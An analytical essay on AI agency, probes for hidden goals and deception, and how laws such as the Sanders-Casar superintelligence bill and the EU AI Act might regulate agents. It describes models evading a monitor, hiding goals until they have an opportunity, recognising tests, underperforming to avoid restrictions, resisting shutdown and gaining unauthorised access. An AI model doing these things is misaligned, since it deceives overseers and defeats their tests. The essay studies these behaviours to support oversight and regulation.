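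Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI agents have genuine agency. Philosophers commonly explain actions by an agent's beliefs and desires, and nobody has shown that AI agents have such states in the traditional sense. Mitchell and colleagues still argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, so their argument about risk does not depend on the strong notion of agency.

Leaving mental states out also avoids a long dispute about whether AI systems have them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that, on many philosophical accounts of belief and desire, systems like language-model agents can have both. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the matter as largely empirical. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests calling AI systems agents to the extent that they adapt their actions *as if* they had beliefs and goals. An inspector can apply that test before the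 dispute is settled.

### Systems that behave alike in tests

An agent that deletes records may believe they are duplicates, or it may want to hide an earlier mistake. If it has a false belief, it will probably stop once someone corrects it, but if it is hiding a mistake, it might look for a less visible way to do so. The damage so far is the same in both cases, but the agent's likely next action and the remedy are different.

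Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that safety researchers need to know a system's attitudes as well as the concepts it uses. A system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war, although both use the concept of war.

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) describes a similar difference between habitual and goal-directed control. A system with habitual control has learned which actions usually bring a reward in which situations. One with goal-directed control represents the possible outcomes, how valuable they are and how its actions lead to them. The two can behave identically in training. Researchers tell them apart in animals by making a reward worthless. An animal acting from habit will keep working for it.

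This experiment observes only behaviour, so someone could still object that mental states are irrelevant. If an inspector could see what a system would do in every possible situation, knowing its goals would not improve the predictions. But real tests cover few situations, and a capable agent may recognise them as tests. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a system with misaligned goals could behave well when doing so serves those goals. It might reveal them only when it has a real opportunity to cause harm, which an inspector can't safely provide. Its internal states can then be evidence of how it would behave in situations nobody has tested.

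### Deception and beliefs about beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. Much misleading behaviour is simpler. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player, however, bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think, and would play differently if she expected something else. In Dennett's terms, she is a second-order intentional system, one with beliefs about beliefs.

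The difference affects which remedies work. A chatbot's flattery can mislead people, but developers can measure it and train the model to flatter less. A model that deceives strategically might detect that it is being tested and behave well during the test.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a model planned a deception or learned it as a reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model rewarded in training for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal the bias, or it may just have acquired a reflex for harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely in such a narrow task, but say only further investigation could settle it.

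The intentional stance is also harder to apply to language models than to animals. An observer who knows that a dog wants food can infer what it believes from where it looks. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and its beliefs can change with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they had great difficulty getting Gemini to drop the claim. They suspect that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed, so it was wrong about its identity but not lying. In other scenarios, Gemini seemed to treat the prompt as fiction and play a dishonest character. A researcher who counted every false statement as deception would have mislabelled both kinds of behaviour.

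### Two attempts to bring mental concepts back

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that AI researchers kept Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency and wrongly dropped the strong one. They would restore parts of the strong notion by requiring agents to have intentionality (acting on beliefs and desires), rationality (acting in ways that follow from a model of the world) and explainability (acting in ways an observer can trace to internal states).

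They show how this could work using *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience. An active-inference agent stores its beliefs as probabilities and its desires as preferences about what it will observe. It chooses actions it expects to bring about the observations it prefers or to reduce its uncertainty.

Wilson and colleagues use the example of a simulated maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random. A cue shows which is which, but an agent that enters either arm first is trapped there. The best plan is to visit the cue and then go to the cheese. The researchers track the agent's empowerment, the measure of its options in bits. At the start it is 1 bit, because the agent can't distinguish the likely results of going left and going right. It falls to 0 in the trap and rises to log₂ 3 (about 1.58 bits) after the agent visits the cue, because all three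 actions then lead to different expected results.

The maze also shows why an inspector might want to read an agent's preferences. An agent that liked shocks and disliked cheese would still visit the cue first, so an inspector who saw only that move could not tell the two agents apart. Reading their stored preferences would reveal the difference before either had moved.

Wilson and colleagues' conclusions about governance are less convincing. They argue that external constraints work on agents with no empowerment, but that highly empowered agents need controls that engage their preferences. Yet the agent in the maze goes from intermediate to high empowerment in a single step, and a locked door would stop it equally well before and after that step.

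Explainability is also a strange requirement for a definition used in safety, because a system whose actions nobody can trace to its internal states counts as less of an agent but is probably harder to control. The agents in the maze meet the requirement because their designers built in separate, readable beliefs and preferences, while nothing inside a language model is labelled that way.

Dung is more cautious and scores systems separately on goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Dung follows Dennett in saying that a system has a goal, in the minimal sense, if attributing the goal helps to predict, understand or control what the system does. A pocket calculator has no goals because it doesn't keep seeking any particular state. Intentionality is much more demanding. Dung proposes that a system has it if the system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and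 endorse or revise them.

Dung thinks that the first four dimensions bear on whether an AI system might seek power, but calls the relevance of intentionality "unclear". Most of this account of risk therefore applies to systems that have goals only in Dennett's undemanding sense. A system that could revise its own goals might be less predictable, though other philosophers have argued that reflection would make dangerous power-seeking less likely.

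### Predicting behaviour from inside a model

Researchers have begun to test whether a model's internal states improve predictions of its behavior. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave open reasoning models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the study tested how well different methods could predict from that reasoning whether the answer would be safe. Some methods used the text, while another used a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as input.

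The methods were compared by F1 score, which combines how many of the safe answers a method finds with how often it is right when it predicts one, up to a maximum of 100. On one set of requests to a small model, the probe scored 69, GPT-4.1-nano reading the text scored 52, and a random baseline scored 27. In a smaller comparison with 60 test examples, a probe trained on only 100 examples also beat GPT-4.1 and a group of graduate students. The text could be misleading, as when the model wrote in one case that the request was illegal and that it should not answer, and then answered it.

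For two models based on DeepSeek's, the probe had the best F1 score, but a classifier that read the text did better on a measure that covers every cut-off between safe and unsafe, slightly for one model and clearly for the other. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the experiment studied obedience to harmful requests, not hidden goals. A probe that predicts a model's answer has not necessarily found a belief or desire, because it could rely on any internal signal that accompanies compliance.

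Arghal and colleagues came closer to testing beliefs. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move to a goal square in simulated grids that were fully visible to it. They trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, then compared the model's moves with the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 82.5 per cent of the moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded one, so many of the model's errors may have come from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a lack of purpose.

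However, about 87 per cent of the moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better than its decoded beliefs did. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoded map was too blurred to locate the model or the goal exactly. When they allowed several candidate locations, agreement rose above the figure for the real grid, but this also gave each move more ways to count as correct. Changing the activations at a single layer did not change the model's moves, so the study does not show that the decoded beliefs caused them.

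The same study found that the model had an unintended tendency to go after keys, using a purely behavioural test that needed no probe. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They think it may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Other probes look for deception directly. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that its probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were 70 to 80 per cent accurate on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90 per cent accurate on reasoning versions. Accuracy here means agreement with the researchers' labels. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, so a probe with a high score might be detecting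 something simpler.

An inspector can't work out how much to trust a probe's warning without knowing the probe's error rates. Measuring those requires some models that researchers already know to be hiding a harmful goal and others that they know are not. Suppose that 1 in 100 models hides a harmful goal, and that all 100 pass the behavioural tests. If a probe flags 90 per cent of the models with hidden goals and 5 per cent of the others, a flagged model has about a 15 per cent chance of hiding one, and an unflagged model about 0.1 per cent. Those estimates would be very useful for deciding which models to investigate. Chalmers adds that standard probes need separate training for each proposition, so they could miss a goal that nobody thought to look for.

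### Represented goals, commitment and consciousness

Some of the disagreement about strong agency arises because "strong" can mean that a system represents a goal, is committed to it, or is conscious. A system can have some of these properties without the others, and some matter more for risk than others.

Represented goals matter because they can help predict what a system will do in untested situations. They are not dangerous in themselves. Chalmers accepts that even a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has the set temperature as its goal. The risk is greater when a system also represents what its overseers know, since it can then work out what they are likely to miss. A system can also do great harm without representing any goal. Knight Capital's trading program did great harm and probably represented none.

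Commitment bears more directly on whether an agent sticks with its goal. It requires more than representing the goal, since an agent could do that in detail and still give up easily. Researchers can often detect commitment by blocking a task and observing how the agent responds, without examining its internals. But internal evidence becomes important when an agent might be holding on to a goal until it has a better opportunity to pursue it.

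Consciousness has no clear bearing on what a system will do to people. An inspector who wants to know whether an agent will delete more customer records does not need to find out whether it is conscious. Dung defines all five dimensions of agency without reference to consciousness, but leaves open whether some forms of agency require it in practice. Consciousness may still matter a great deal to how people should treat AI systems, because on the dominant view a being matters morally if it can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences.

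## Whether a definition by effects can be applied before harm occurs

If a definition of agency depends on a system's effects, using it in a safety rule requires predicting those effects, because the rule must apply before they occur. The record shows only the effects the system has already had. An inspector who reads a model's internal states faces the same problem of finding out what the model will do before it does it.

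Courts can apply some laws after harm occurs. If a company's agent deletes a customer's files, for example, a court can order compensation even if nobody classified the agent in advance. But compensation doesn't help when the harm is too large to pay for, or when it removes the people who would enforce the judgment. Drink-driving laws instead limit blood alcohol, which police can measure before a crash and which predicts crashes fairly well. It is unclear whether AI systems have a similar property that regulators could measure before harm occurs to predict a system's effects.

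### Three legal definitions

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action" or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". The Act was written to settle whether contracts made by computers are valid, and under it they can be, even if no person knew about them. Unlike the classic criteria, which date from the same decade, the definition mentions neither goals nor social ability. It is close to independent consequential action but does not require the action to be consequential. It is easy to apply in advance because anyone can check whether a person reviews what the program does.

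The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs. Those outputs must be able to "influence physical or virtual environments". This condition refers to effects, but it is so weak that a spam filter meets it. Most duties under the Act depend on what the system is for, such as screening job applicants, and more autonomy does not in itself bring more duties.

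The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closest to a definition by effects. It is not law, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Under the bill, a system counts as superintelligent if it outperforms people at cognitive tasks, or if it is capable enough to devise and carry out a plan that would destroy humanity or strip it of power. A system can meet either criterion without having harmed anyone. Because the second criterion covers the capability to cause an effect, someone would have to establish that capability before the effect occurred.

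The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article opposing the bill, says this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the characteristics also include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

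The bill's sponsors have given two accounts of how it would treat AI systems that can resist shutdown. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, calls "subverting shutdown commands" a dangerous capability and says a new federal agency would supervise its removal. But Sanders's office said in a statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, that the bill would outlaw systems with such abilities. A developer could then no longer keep the system by repairing it, as the summary would allow.

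The table applies the three texts to a household thermostat, a coding agent with access to a company's live (production) systems, and a capable research model that nobody has deployed.

| System | Electronic Transactions Act | EU AI Act | Superintelligence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Fits the wording, but the Act matters only if the thermostat buys something | No, if it follows a fixed rule; probably yes, if it learns the household's habits | No |
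| Coding agent with production access | Yes, when it makes transactions that nobody reviews | Yes, with duties that depend mainly on its use | Yes, if it has a precursor trait |
| Undeployed research model | No, because nobody is using it for transactions | Mostly exempt until release or use | Yes, if it has a precursor trait |

The coding agent's access to production systems largely determines how much damage it can do, but this access makes little difference to the agent's classification under any of the three legal texts. Classification depends on whether a person reviews the action under the first text, mainly on the system's purpose under the second, and on its abilities under the third. If the company withdrew the agent's permission to delete customer records, the agent would be much safer, but its legal classification would probably stay the same.

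Only the bill clearly covers the research model, because it forbids anyone to develop, possess or fund a banned system, or to deploy one even internally. This is an advantage because the main model in the July 2026 incident was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that applies only from release would have come too late. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders cited that incident when he announced the bill.

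### A ban without a line to obey

A developer who wants to obey the bill has to know whether a model could disempower humanity. No experiment can settle this directly, because a successful demonstration would be the catastrophe. If the model fails in a simulation, that shows only that it failed under those conditions. Developers subject to a ban defined by the worst outcome therefore know what they must avoid causing, but not at what point they must stop development.

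The penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, make this more serious. Reason points out that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in American criminal law usually means consciously disregarding a serious risk. A developer who never tested for a trait might therefore be safer in court than one who tested and got a worrying but unclear result, in which case the ban would discourage the tests it depends on.

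The other branch of the definition has a different weakness, because whether a model meets it depends on which people the model is compared with. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls the proposal "naive about the complexities in benchmarking". A model might beat the average adult in nine out of ten fields but the best specialist in only four. It would then exceed human performance in most fields on the first comparison but not on the second. The sponsors' summary refers to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill text as covering systems that beat people in most domains. Stan's version is narrower, but neither description specifies the comparison group.

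The precursor traits are the sponsors' attempt at a more usable threshold, and developers can test for most of them. But the traits may already be common. Reason notes that the sponsors said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. A court would have to decide whether 26 per cent amounts to automating "the process", but a developer would need the answer before training the next model.

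Sanders and Casar could reply that the ban is deliberately broad because they think today's most advanced systems are already too dangerous. But a broad ban fits badly with the rest of the bill, which would pause advanced AI only until a new department had written safety rules, after which companies could apply for a charter. If the leading models already have a precursor trait, the permanent ban would cover them, and the department would have few leading models left to license.

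The trait of deceiving humans raises a further problem, because it could mean either the ability to deceive or the tendency to do so. Any model that can write a convincing villain can probably write a convincing lie, and almost any good coding agent can edit a script that would shut it down. A ban on these abilities would cover nearly every capable model, including those that never misuse them. A ban on the tendencies would cover fewer models, but tendencies are harder to measure. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiments, the same model complied at once in anywhere from 7 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on its instructions.

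One part of the bill does give developers a clear line. Stan reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The EU AI Act uses almost the same figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A developer can estimate the number before training starts. For a typical language model it is roughly

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and falls below the line. With 17 trillion tokens it needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵ and falls above it, though the two models would be almost equally capable.

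A precise limit such as 10²⁵ operations is easy to obey, but it is only loosely connected to danger and goes out of date. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could match today's 10²⁵-operation model with an eighth of the operations, well below the limit. Scher (2025) similarly concedes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make a draft treaty less effective.

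### Tests that stand in for effects

The objections are strongest against a ban that tries to specify the outcome. A regulator can instead require evidence of what a system can do, what it can reach, and why that combination is acceptable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix and the causal test of agency could both help provide this evidence, since testers can apply them to a planned deployment or a simulation.

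Suppose the effect to prevent is the coding agent causing the permanent loss of customer records. In a *capability test*, testers put the agent in a copy of the live system, give it a task for which deleting records is an easy shortcut, and see whether it can and does delete them. The agent's *permissions* determine what it could reach in the real system. For example, the company might let it change the website's code but not delete records or access the backups.

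A *safety case* joins such evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Britain began requiring safety cases from operators of offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. For the coding agent, the main claim might be that the agent can't destroy the only copy of a record. The company would support it by showing that the agent's account can't alter the backups, that staff recently restored the whole database from them, and that the agent can't obtain another account. A reviewer can challenge each of these claims before the agent starts work. The last would probably be the hardest to show.

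Marcus prefers a rule of this kind to the ban. He quotes a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that would let developers build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after demonstrating "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. "Sufficient" is as vague as much of the bill's wording, but developers would get the authority's answer before building the system. Under the ban, they would have to guess, and a court might later disagree. The bill has a similar procedure, in which companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. Those provisions look much easier to apply than the ban.

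A vague definition also does less damage when it only decides which systems to examine. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. According to LegisLetter, a site that summarises bills, the programme would have to cover systems that can work for long stretches without supervision, think at least as well as people in most fields, and perhaps alter themselves to escape human control. These phrases are no more exact than those in the superintelligence bill, but applying them to a harmless system by mistake would lead to an unnecessary assessment rather than a prison sentence.

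The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced, is even milder. Common Dreams reports that it would direct the government's standards institute to publish voluntary guidelines on how organisations can safely deploy AI agents. These guidelines could directly address the coding agent's production access, which the three definitions don't cover, but would probably do little about the undeployed research model.

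### When access changes after the test

A test result applies to a model with a particular set of tools, and companies often change those tools. Suppose the coding agent can send email outside the company and passes its tests. A month later, an engineer also lets it read customer records so it can investigate complaints. Each permission may be harmless alone, but together they allow the agent to leak the records.

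An agent with ten tools can use them in 1,023 combinations of one or more, and an eleventh tool raises that to 2,047. Nobody will test them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter.

The definition in the sponsors' summary partly addresses this by including a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" superhuman abilities, so a developer couldn't avoid the ban by removing a tool just before the test. But connecting a language model to a new tool can take an afternoon, so this wording makes the developer responsible for everything that someone might soon attach to the model.

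A better remedy is to approve the model and its permissions together, so that the approval lapses when either changes significantly. Aviation regulators similarly require new approval for a major change to an aircraft's design. Reapproval works only for changes that people make, and the agents in the July incident gained access that OpenAI had not granted. The safety case therefore has to include an attempt to break the barriers meant to contain the agent, preferably by agents at least as capable as it is.

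### When a model recognises the test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully during tests and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, if training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests.

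A simple model shows how much this could distort the results. Let m be the rate at which an agent oversteps its limits in real work and q the share of tests it recognises. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, testers will observe a rate of

m × (1 − q).

Suppose m is 2 per cent. In 500 tests that the agent never recognised, testers would expect ten violations. If the agent recognised 90 per cent of the tests, testers would expect one violation and would have about a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. In 100,000 real tasks, the same agent would commit about 2,000 violations. More tests of the same kind would help only slowly, because the agent would recognise most of those too. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score in OpenAI's test of blocked tasks is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the test is realistic.

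A model can also spoil a test of ability if it recognizes the test. A model that could automate AI research might do the work badly if it had learned that a high score would lead to restrictions. A high score is therefore good evidence of the ability, but a low score is weaker evidence of its absence. Identifying the precursor traits depends on such tests, so a model could escape the ban by underperforming.

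Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to build tests from records of real tasks and to keep monitoring agents once they are in use. Monitoring finds some harms only after they have begun. That is acceptable for a coding agent whose mistakes the company can undo, but much less so for an agent that controls a laboratory.

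Permissions have an advantage over behavioural tests because a database that blocks deletions does so whether or not the agent detects that it is being observed. For a system that may recognise its tests, a regulator should give more weight to limits on access than to a record of good behaviour, and should assume that the system's abilities are greater than its scores suggest.
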